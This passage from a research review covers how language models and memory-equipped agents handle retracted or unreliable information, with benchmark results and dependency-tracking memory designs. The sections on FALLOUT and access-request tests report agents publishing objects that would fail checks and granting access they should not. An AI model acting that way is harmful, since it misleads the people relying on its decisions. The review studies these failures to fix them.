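| GPT-5.1 | no | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | no | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | no | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-4-31B | no | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | yes | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | yes | 0.01 | 0.07 |

With rules that have exceptions, GPT-5.1 answered correctly after only 3.5% of the defeating updates.

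Several models correctly labelled an update's effect on a conclusion but didn't revise the conclusion accordingly. In these conversations, Sadhu and colleagues also asked whether each update strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating updates as weakening, but gave the right answer about the conclusion only 20.3% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%.

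When Sadhu and colleagues had models label the update before answering the main question, most of the models they tried answered less accurately after defeating updates. The labels also got worse, with Gemma-4-31B's labeling accuracy falling from 97.0% to 26.4%. Good labels seem to depend partly on having just considered the main question, so they are weaker evidence of understanding than they first appear.

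GPT-5.1 wrongly changed its answer after fewer than 1% of updates about unrelated branches of a hierarchy, while Llama-3.1-8B did so after 36%. A model that rarely changes its answer does well on such updates, so a test of withdrawal needs both these and updates that should change the answer.

In DERELAB, the correct answer is "no" for a defeated conclusion and "unknown" only for an undetermined case. Its results are therefore mostly about contrary evidence. The removals in DeltaLogic are closer to a retraction.

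### The influence of corrected text

A language model computes the vectors for each word from that word and the ones before it. By the time a correction arrives, the model has already computed the vectors for the original statement, so the correction can only affect what the model computes afterwards.

In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) measured how much influence a statement retains after it is corrected. Each of the 200 items contains a statement and a correction, such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The text then continues "To confirm, the meeting is on", and Ding compared the probabilities of the two days as the next word.

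Merely mentioning Thursday might make it more likely, so in a control version the first sentence says that the dinner is on Thursday. The pull of the old value is the difference between the two versions:

pull = [log P(Thursday) − log P(Monday)] after the correction − [log P(Thursday) − log P(Monday)] in the control

A pull of one nat, the unit used with natural logarithms, multiplies the odds of the old value over the new one by e, or about 2.7.

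Ding tested nine open models with 3 to 70 billion weights. In eight of them, the pull toward the old value was 0.6 to 2.3 nats, which multiplies that value's odds by about 1.8 to 10. The ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, shifted away from the old value by 2.2 nats.

Even with a positive pull, the model may not give the old answer. If the odds of Thursday against Monday are 1 to 50 in the control, a pull of 2 nats raises them to about 7 to 50. The probability of Thursday rises from 2% to 13%, so Monday is still much more likely. A positive pull resembles the continued influence of corrected information in people, though the cause may be different.

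To find out how the old value reaches the answer, Ding blocked attention between selected parts of the text. Blocking the answer's access to the correction increased the old value's pull in all nine models, which suggests that the method works. In six models, blocking the answer's access to the old statement left the pull intact, but blocking all the later text's access to it removed most or all of the pull. In these models, the old value therefore reached the answer through the later text, including the correction. In the other three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the answer drew on the old statement directly.

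Ding concludes that adding a correction is a weaker intervention than deleting the corrected text. If a developer deletes the old statement and anything the model has concluded from it, then reruns the model on the remaining text, the model recomputes all the later vectors, and the old statement can no longer influence them.

A correction also supplies a new value that competes with the old one. Ding didn't test a withdrawal that gives no new value, such as a message that the announcement about the meeting was unreliable. The old value might have even more influence in that case.

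In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied how long an old value keeps its influence in eight open models. They used conversations in which a user asks for a service and later changes a detail. For each model, they made 214 pairs of conversations that mention the same value in the same place. The final cue leaves that value current in one conversation and replaces it in the other. They then hid the mention from the later text.

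Hiding the mention of a value reduced the model's relative support for that value by an average of 14.66 log-probability units when the value was current, and by 6.31 when the user had replaced it. An update therefore weakens the influence of an old mention. The 6.31 figure is hard to interpret alone because hiding the only mention of a value would reduce its support anyway.

The new value's advantage over the old one also shrank as the conversation continued. Just after an update, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four models showed no detectable difference, and the other four depended more on the old mention. Hiding the old mention at that point still shifted the balance between the values by 4.73 to 11.59 units. A user who reports a retraction early in a long conversation may therefore need to repeat it.

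Larger models were better at using the right value. In a related test, models had to choose the current value in both members of a matched pair. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model did so for 2.7% of pairs, and a 70-billion-weight Llama model did so for 72.1%.

### How much an unreliable source should count

A user can also state how reliable a source is when introducing it. Bayes' rule then determines how much the source should change the reader's mind.

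Suppose a question has four possible answers, and a reader gives A a probability of 40%, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%. A source then names B. The source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random, so it would name B with probability r if B is correct and (1 − r)/3 if another answer is correct.

With four answers, a source that guesses is right 25% of the time. At r = 25%, the source is equally likely to name B whether or not B is correct:

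1. For B, multiply 0.30 by 0.25 to get 0.075.
2. For the other three answers together, multiply 0.70 by 0.25 to get 0.175.
3. The new probability of B is 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.175) = 30%, the same as before.

| Accuracy of the source | Chance it names B if B is correct | Chance it names B if B is wrong | New probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 10% | 75% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 12.5% |

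In general, the source should change the log-odds of its answer by log(3r/(1 − r)), which is zero at 25% and negative below that.

In numerical terms, withdrawing a source's support means treating its accuracy as equal to chance. A source's answer is evidence against that answer only if the source does worse than chance, and a reader needs a separate reason to believe that it does.

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues compared two small open models, Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, with this standard. They told the models that a predictor of a given accuracy had chosen a particular answer to a multiple-choice question. The models reasoned in writing before they answered. By sampling at least 200 answers per question with and without the hint, the researchers measured how far it moved the log-odds of the suggested answer, in nats:

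| Stated accuracy | Shift under Bayes' rule | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +1.72 | +2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | +3.30 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |

A hint from the chance-level source should have had no effect, but it multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about 5 in Gemma and 15 in Qwen. Even a predictor that was supposedly always wrong made its answer more likely. Qwen's response to the 95% accurate source was almost exactly right, but this is little evidence that it judged the source well, because its response was large at every accuracy.

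Both models did respond to an outright denial. When the hint said that a professor thought the answer was not B, for example, the log-odds of that answer fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. In Pollock's terms, the models handled rebutting evidence much better than undercutting evidence.

Warnings reduced the effect but did not remove it. A suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds by 0.44 in both models, compared with over 2 when the suggestion came from the user's dog. In another test, the professor's suggestion appeared in a passage that looked like a search result. Telling Qwen that the passage was untrustworthy and not to rely on the suggested answer lowered the shift from 3.67 to 1.71.

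*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports more favourable results. Its models followed a claim more often as the stated accuracy of the source increased, and an apparently credible outside source influenced them more than the user's opinion did. The two papers are compatible, because a model can give more weight to more accurate sources and still give too much to a source that should have none. The models that Guo and colleagues tested also tended to respond more to the most accurate sources.

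### Frontier and reasoning models

Guo and colleagues chose models with 2 to 4 billion weights because sampling so many answers from large models would take too much computing. Their results may not apply to the best models.

In DERELAB, written reasoning reduced Qwen3-32B's bias gap for rules with exceptions from 0.67 to 0.01. But GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, had a gap of 0.67 on the same conversations. Sadhu and colleagues tested only these two reasoning setups, so their results don't show which is more typical.

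ArgGYM, published in September 2026, tests more recent models on formal sets of arguments that can rebut or undercut one another. A program computes which claims survive. In one of the twelve tasks, the model must identify which claims change status after an update and give their new statuses, which is almost what relabelling does in a truth maintenance system.

Across all twelve tasks, the best model that Deveci and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, completely solved 82.4% of the problems at its highest reasoning setting and 61.5% at its lowest. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 62.9% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 45.0%. On one task, which asks where the support for a claim fails and what defeats it, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved only 57.5%.

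Models often got most of a problem right. When asked for the statuses of several claims, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 89.7 out of 100 for partial correctness but solved only 34.2% of the problems completely. A single wrong status can matter a lot if other conclusions depend on that claim. Deveci and colleagues didn't test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models.

A frontier model may also handle a replacement well and a withdrawal badly. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave models documents labelled with web addresses, such as those of Encyclopaedia Britannica and a fan fiction site. The documents described invented agencies, crimes and disasters, so the models couldn't already know the answers. The instructions told them to ignore untrustworthy sources. In one task, only a bad source contained the answer, so the model should have replied "I don't know". In another, a good source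 and a bad one disagreed. The last task was to write a summary without using the bad source. These are the error rates when the bad source was fan fiction and the good one was Britannica:

| Model | Only fan fiction has the answer | Britannica contradicts it | Summary from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
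| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose Britannica's answer when there was one, but otherwise it almost always repeated the fan fiction's answer instead of leaving the question unanswered.

The models could rank the sources correctly when asked, so they had the information they needed. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, but still included a grant programme from the story in its summary. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

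Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap between judging a source and acting on that judgment. They tested three Claude 4.5 models, GPT-5.4 and two open models. Each model read a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates, then gave its own estimate. In some versions, one source supported its estimate with impossible statistics, such as a confidence interval far too narrow for the sample size.

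When shown the claim alone and asked to review it, all six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. They usually missed a subtler error in another scenario. In the discussion, they gave the source about the same weight whether its statistics were valid or impossible. Pradhan and Goley measured this weight as

(model's estimate − average of the others) / (source's estimate − average of the others)

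The weight is 0 if the model's estimate matches the other sources and 1 if it matches the doubtful source's figure. In one example, the others averaged about 82% and the doubtful source gave 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but still estimated 52–55%, which gives the doubtful source a weight of 0.8 to 0.9. When only the doubtful source disagreed, Claude Opus 4.5 gave it an average weight of 0.67 if its statistics were impossible and 0.68 if they were valid.

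Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist that named the statistical errors to look for. They concluded that it made models sceptical of everything, because models that gave less weight to the impossible statistics also gave less weight to the valid ones. Their figures suggest that some models were partly selective. The weight Opus gave the source fell by 0.39 when the statistics were impossible and by 0.18 when they were valid. For GPT-5.4, it fell by 0.22 and 0.04. But a model that discounts sound evidence after a warning makes the same mistake as a doctor who stops trusting registry Q because trial R was retracted. Unlike a retraction notice, the checklist didn't name the source at fault.

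## Dependency records in the memory of language-model agents

A model that reads a claim and a warning about its source in the same context often still gives the claim too much weight. Agents that work over many sessions face a further difficulty, because the claim and the warning may never appear in the same context. Suppose an agent reads trial report R in March and saves a note that doctors should prescribe the drug R tested. In May, a user mentions that the journal has retracted R. In June, a doctor asks whether to prescribe the drug, and the agent's software retrieves the March note but not the user's message about the retraction, because that message doesn't mention prescribing.

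Software outside the model can handle a discredited source much as truth maintenance systems did, by recording what each note depends on and withholding a note from the model when something the note depends on fails. The model then doesn't have to discount the withdrawn conclusion. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) draws on Doyle's work to recommend that agents keep the source, version and reason behind each claim.

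### A failure that no single record mentions

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, studied agents that publish software and other products and can first check each one with a verification service. Checks take time and money, so the agents save the results and reuse them.

In one simulated history, a user pastes a document about a software library called grouse v2. The library uses a machine-learning model, aspen v3, which is authenticated with a digital key, onyx v4. The agent checks all three in session 1, and they pass. In session 23, the user mentions in passing that someone has revoked the key. In session 29, the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2. The agent finds its record that the library passed and publishes the library. Every record in its memory was true when written, but the library would now fail the check.

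The verification service applies this rule to each version v:

pass(v) = own(v) ∧ pass(u₁) ∧ … ∧ pass(uₙ)

Here own(v) means that nothing is wrong with v itself, and u₁ to uₙ are its parents, the versions it directly depends on. Revoking the key makes own(onyx v4) false. Aspen v3 then fails because its parent does, and grouse v2 fails because aspen v3 does, though nothing is wrong with either version itself.

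A more capable model wouldn't help if the retrieved records don't mention the key. Suppose two memory stores are identical except that one contains a record of the key's revocation. If the software retrieves the same ten records from both, and none mentions the key, the agent receives identical text. It then has no basis for deciding differently, even though it should publish in one case and not in the other. It can decide correctly in both cases only by running the check again, which memory was supposed to make unnecessary.

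### Recording dependencies early and checking them late

When an agent reaches a verdict, the facts behind it are usually in its context. When one of those facts later fails, the verdict usually isn't. Tether, the system that Wang and colleagues built, therefore records dependencies at the first point and uses them at every later one:

1. After each session, a language model called the writer reads the transcript and some related records, and saves new records.
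2. When it saves a verdict, it lists the exact versions that the verdict depends on.
3. Before each new request, ordinary code searches the whole store for versions with a failed or unsettled verdict, or with a newer version on record. It then follows the recorded links to everything that depends on them.
4. If this search reaches a passing verdict, the code shows it to the agent as "null", meaning not established.

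A null verdict is like an OUT label because it doesn't imply that the library fails. The code never changes the stored verdict, so the verdict should count as passing again once everything it depends on is sound. That would meet the requirement to restore conclusions, but none of the simulated histories reinstates a revoked object, so the experiments don't test this.

Unlike Doyle's system, Tether recomputes these labels at every read instead of storing them. In a version that did store them, the agent published 2.0% of the objects with an upstream failure, up from 0.3%. The writer read the stored nulls in later sessions, sometimes changed them back to "passed", and more often left failed objects marked as passing.

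### Results on FALLOUT

Wang and colleagues tested Tether on FALLOUT, a benchmark that generates long conversations about software, research and manufacturing. Its main version has 60 histories and 720 requests to publish a total of 2,903 objects. Every memory system receives the same conversations. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, with reasoning turned off, acts as both writer and agent.

The table covers objects that depend, directly or indirectly, on something that has failed. The figures for checks are averages over all objects.

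| Memory | Objects with an upstream failure that the agent published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts, with no links | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, ignoring every earlier verdict after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

With separate facts, the agent published 55% of the objects one step from a failure and 71% of those three or more steps away. When it accepted or rejected an outdated verdict without a check, it published 645 of 657 objects if its retrieved records didn't mention the failure and 199 of 318 if they did, so having the evidence in context was often not enough. Showing the whole store to both the writer and the agent reduced the overall rate only to 25%.

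Tether used 37% fewer checks than verifying everything. Ignoring every earlier verdict after any failure was as safe as Tether but took 32% more checks, because the agent rechecked almost every object that the failure hadn't affected.

The three existing systems don't record what a verdict depends on. Mem0 extracts facts from conversations, and A-Mem links notes on related subjects. Graphiti marks a fact as expired when a newer one contradicts it, but a revoked key doesn't contradict the statement that a library passed. A-Mem and Graphiti were fairly safe mainly because the agent rechecked most objects, even before anything had failed. When the researchers told the agent to rely on its memory in another version of the benchmark, it published 37% of the affected objects with A-Mem, 26% with Graphiti and 12% with Tether.

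### Where the dependencies come from

People in conversation don't report justifications the way Doyle's problem solver did, so a language model has to find the dependencies in what they write, and it can miss some.

In the main FALLOUT test, users stated each dependency in the message that asked for the check, and Tether's writer recorded 99.8% of them. When users stated the dependencies in an earlier session, the writer recorded 84.0%, and the agent published 9.4% of the affected objects. When users stated them afterwards, the writer recorded 65.8%, and the agent published 22.1%. Missing links account for nearly all of these errors, since the agent published 40 of the 81 affected objects whose recorded chain lacked a link and 1 of the 370 whose chain was complete.

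Tether's results also depend on the model. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as both writer and agent, the agent published 0.6% of affected objects, but with two Qwen3.5 models it published 11% and 30%. With separate facts instead of Tether, the rates for the same three models were 20%, 84% and 78%, so Tether helped with all three. With the weakest writer, most of the remaining errors came from failures or links that the writer hadn't recorded.

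Wang and colleagues also replayed 24 real security advisories for software written in Go. When a user forwarded an advisory and asked for new checks, the agent published none of the products that depended on the vulnerable software. When the user mentioned the advisory while asking for something else, the writer usually failed to connect its version range with the affected software, and the agent published two-thirds of the directly affected products. It still published none of the products further downstream, but only because Tether treats any newer version as a reason to recheck. Without that rule, it published 54% of them.

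Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, assume that a complete record of dependencies already exists. When they deleted 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in service, and when they deleted 5%, 61.8% did. If every item depended on a chain of d links, and each link were missing with probability p, the share that stayed in service would be 1 − (1 − p)^d. The results roughly fit d = 19. FALLOUT's chains are much shorter, and deleting 5% of Tether's links let the agent publish only 5.8% of affected objects. A dependency record that works well on short chains might therefore fail badly on long ones.

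Once the links between claims are available, they are easy to follow. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that checks whether a chatbot's next statement is still supported by the conversation. A language model classifies each message as one or more of eight operations, such as observing, hypothesising, supporting or revising. Ordinary code then updates a map of which claims depend on which.

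The researchers tested whether the map could be used to find every step that depends on a failed premise, using 64 cases. Following all links gave the exact answer in every case, while following only direct links gave it in 13. GPT-4o, an older model, also solved all 64 when given only the relevant chain, and 61 when given the full 51,000-token outline. The advantage of code here is mainly speed, since each search takes less than a millionth of a second.

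Building the map was harder. With the clearest instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.91 out of 1 at classifying the messages in a test conversation, and a small Qwen model scored 0.59. The verifier helped most when information had changed. In long, open-ended conversations, it scored 0.249 on questions that involved a revised premise, compared with 0.202 for ordinary retrieval. The two methods scored about the same on other questions.

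A dependency may also be unstated. If a team changes a trip's destination, an earlier recommendation to take a certain train is no longer useful, even if no message mentions the train again. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for agents that rejoin a team after an absence. The system first applies any explicit replacements or cancellations. A language model then suggests which later events might undermine each old record, and a second step checks each suggestion against the evidence.

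On a test of such unstated changes, TRACE scored 52% with a Qwen model, compared with 30% for the best simpler method, and 89% with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 70%. In a smaller comparison, CUPMem, which updates its records as new information arrives, scored 81% to TRACE's 59% but used about four times as many tokens. TRACE did not consistently improve results when the updates were explicit.

### More than two labels, and questions about the past

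Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe their system as a truth maintenance system for memories in ordinary language. Instead of IN and OUT, it has four labels, which raise or lower a record's retrieval score:

| Label | Meaning | Score change for questions about the present |
|---|---|---|
| Active | current | +0.12 |
| Needs verification | depends on something that has changed | +0.04 |
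| Historical only | kept mainly for questions about the past | −0.10 |
| Superseded | newer evidence has replaced it | −0.22 |

Suppose an agent learns that a hotel has sold out. The record this news replaces is labeled as superseded, a claim based on it as needing verification, and a decision that used the claim as historical. The language model may still receive records with any of these labels, whereas the problem solver in a truth maintenance system uses only beliefs labeled IN.

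These labels distinguish claims that lost their support from claims that never had any, both of which would be labeled OUT. An agent may need that distinction to answer "What did you recommend in March, and why?" after it has withdrawn the recommendation. A language model that overwrote old records with new information answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, compared with 100% for PACMI. TRACE can also keep rejected records for later audits while preventing the returning agent from acting on them.

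PACMI answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. This is only weak evidence that following dependencies helps, because the benchmark supplied the links and PACMI's other features accounted for most of the gain. Without a step that checks whether a question assumes something outdated, accuracy fell to 83%. When PACMI did not pass changes on to dependent records, errors rose from 3 to 11, an increase that was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Each test had only six old memories, so the model usually saw the new evidence anyway.

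None of the labels quite fits trial report R. "Superseded" implies that something has replaced the report, as happens to the old fact in every change in PACMI's benchmark. "Needs verification" suits the recommendation to prescribe the drug, but records with that label still get a small bonus in retrieval, so the model could easily receive the recommendation and repeat it.

### Noticing a change and repairing the conclusion

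Truth maintenance systems leave the problem solver to recalculate a withdrawn result. In agent memory, a language model often has to do that work, and *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well it does so. In the paper's example, an assistant stores a list of a person's important contacts, worked out from the calendar using that person's own definition of "important". The list may become wrong if someone deletes a meeting or the person changes the definition.

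For conclusions that should change, let m be the share that the memory failed to mark as outdated, r the accuracy of the conclusions it worked out again, and a the accuracy of the rest. Overall accuracy is then

(1 − m)r + ma

After the researchers changed some definitions, a memory that marked nothing as outdated was 7.5% accurate. Another memory marked nearly everything as outdated, but its model, Qwen3.5-9B, worked out only 6.7% of the new values correctly. Its accuracy was therefore about 6.7%, so finding the outdated conclusions did not improve accuracy. Ordinary code recalculated all the new values correctly.

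Four open models got at most 25% of these recalculated values right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.8% when it saw every relevant record, close to the 97.3% from exact recalculation. A strong model can therefore repair conclusions, but it has to read up to 44,000 tokens for each one.

MemShift also tests deletion, after which many questions should get no answer, a case most editing benchmarks lack. With Qwen3.5-9B, a memory that only added new records handled 9.0% of the changed items correctly after deletions, and one that also marked items as outdated handled 58.2%. A system that stored no conclusions and searched the remaining records for each question scored 71.3%. Working from the sources each time is thus a reasonable alternative to tracking dependencies, but this system did worse on unchanged items, scoring 64.8% compared with 84.8% for the memory that marked outdated items.

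Lists of cited sources turned out to be incomplete justifications. One memory marked a conclusion as outdated when the user changed its definition, or when something changed in the records it cited or in others grouped with them, such as messages in the same thread. It detected every new definition but missed many later changes, and overall it missed 16.9% of the changed conclusions in the test of ordinary revisions and 32.4% in the test of new definitions. Most of the misses involved records that became relevant later, such as a new meeting that made someone an important contact, or records that had become too old to count. A list of important contacts depends on there being no other qualifying meetings. Doyle would have put that condition in the OUT-list, but citations cover only the IN-list.

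After a deletion or correction, MemoRepair withdraws everything that depends on the source, tries to rebuild items from what remains, and restores those that pass its tests. Delete/Rederive follows the same order in databases. MemoRepair scores each item as its value minus 0.3 times the computation needed to rebuild it, and chooses the set with the highest total. Suppose a summary has a value of 1 and takes 4 units of computation to rebuild, and a procedure that needs the summary has a value of 1 and takes 1 unit. The summary scores −0.2 and the procedure 0.7, so rebuilding both gives a total of 0.5, which is better than rebuilding neither.

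With complete links, MemoRepair left no affected items in service, while six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of them. This follows from its design, which withdraws everything the links reach. It was less successful at rebuilding, restoring 22.4% of the candidates after deletions on one benchmark and 5.1% on another. Trying to rebuild everything raised these figures only to 24.6% and 5.5%, so most of the candidates couldn't be recovered without the deleted source.

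The table compares these systems. The MemShift row describes the researchers' own test memory.

| System | Source of the links | What detects a failure | What happens to dependent items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | a model reading the conversation | the same model | the agent sees them as unsettled and rechecks |
| MemoRepair | a complete record, supplied in advance | an outside report | it withdraws them, then rebuilds some |
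| PACMI | the benchmark | a model comparing new evidence with old records | they get a weaker label |
| TRACE | recorded links and a model's judgment | explicit updates and a model | it withholds them from the returning agent |
| MemShift | the source type or the records cited | code that watches for changes | a model or a program works them out again |
| *Grounded Continuation* | a model reading the conversation | the same model | it flags statements that depend on them |

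### Claims with a second source

In the drug example, trial R and registry Q both support claim b, that the drug is safe at 10 mg. Tether's rule requires every parent to pass, which is right for a library that needs all its components but wrong for a claim with two independent sources. If Tether's writer listed both R and Q under b, retracting R would make b unsettled. PACMI has the same problem because it keeps the label furthest from "active" when several paths reach a record. One failed source can therefore weaken b, whereas a truth maintenance system keeps b IN as long as it has a valid justification. Neither Tether's benchmark nor PACMI's includes a claim with two independent sources.

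MemoRepair would withdraw b and could then rebuild it from the registry. The verifier from He and colleagues can record two arguments for b, each with its own support, but it checks a statement using only the one argument linked to that statement. If the linked argument were the one from R, the verifier would flag b as unsupported.

Some designs account for a conclusion's alternative support. *Weaver* (Zheng, Mao and Shi, 2026) describes a system that infers a user's preferences from old conversations. It groups the evidence for each conclusion, and the conclusion stands as long as at least one complete group is valid. These groups work like Doyle's justifications, except that a language model judges whether each one is sufficient. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) presents StateGraph, which also checks for alternative support before revising a memory. The paper warns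 that wrong judgments about dependencies can cause both missed and unnecessary revisions.

### How summaries lose the source

Dependency records are useful only if they survive later processing. Many memory systems regularly summarise or merge old records to save space. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that a summary can score well on recall tests while dropping the source information needed for an audit or reversal.

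Merging can also remove the signs that a claim was uncertain. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested Mem0 and LangMem, which turn conversations into short facts. Given a casual remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion, Mem0 stored that Alice had administrator access. A control system kept each message word for word.

Kwon then gave different versions of this false claim to agents that decide whether to grant access requests. Alice was really entitled only to view files. The table gives the share of requests that the agents wrongly granted:

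| Stored claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is an administrator | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, attributed to an official record | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is *probably* an administrator | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| The claim was recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

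The repeated 81% reflects the mix of requests in the test. The agents responded to how confident the claim sounded and mostly ignored where it came from. "Reportedly" was a particularly weak warning, and four of the five models treated a claim containing it like a plain statement of fact.

This can happen without deception. In another test, Alice had been an administrator but had lost that access in a session that was never passed to the memory system. The agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. The agent granted none when the same conversation included the correction. These tests are small and constructed, but they resemble the case of a trial report that an agent summarised before the journal retracted it.

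Telling agents not to trust the stored claim stopped the wrong decisions but also made them refer every request to a person, even when the claim was correct. Adding a reliable staff directory worked better. The three models Kwon tested with it made no wrong grants and still approved legitimate requests. Instructing the memory system to preserve uncertainty reduced wrong grants from 45% to 10%.

Software can also protect source information. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a working system in which the step that merged records had silently deleted details of where they came from. Its developers added an automatic test that fails if this happens again. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) goes further and requires every stored claim to keep links to the passages it came from.

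*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) lets agents follow such links back to the original evidence. The paper examines tasks that an agent always solved without memory but failed with it, and traces 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. In one case, the rule that the agent had derived from a task contradicted the record of that task.

Repeated summarising can degrade an agent's memory even when the original material is sound. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports experiments in which memories built from correct solutions became less useful as a model kept rewriting them. An agent that kept the original records could use them to rebuild a faulty summary.

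### Beliefs outside the store

A dependency record controls what software retrieves from the store, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training. FALLOUT provides little evidence about this, because most of its objects are invented and the model has no earlier beliefs about them. The agent also has a verification service that always gives the right answer, so it can check again when Tether withdraws a verdict.

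An agent that advises doctors usually has no such service. After the retraction, its software might correctly withhold the note that doctors should prescribe the drug. But the model could still recommend the drug if it learned to do so from guidelines in its training text. Tether's code would have no link to follow, because what the model learned in training was never in the store.

Zhao and colleagues measured this gap for a 7-billion-weight Llama model with additional training on how to use software tools. They invalidated some of the material behind that training and compared two repairs:

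| Repair | Actions that used invalidated information | Suppression of the invalidated training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.7% |
| Repairing the memory store only | 0% | 12.5% |
| Unlearning in the weights only | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| Both | 0% | 86.4% |

The first column counts uses of invalidated items in the store, so repairing the store reduces the count to zero. The second measures how far the model stopped reproducing the invalidated training, and repairing the store hardly changed it.

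If the writer saves a recommendation that came from the weights, the new note may have no link to R. Even a system that requires a source for every note might accept the agent's own answer as that source. A later search for everything that depends on R would then miss the note.
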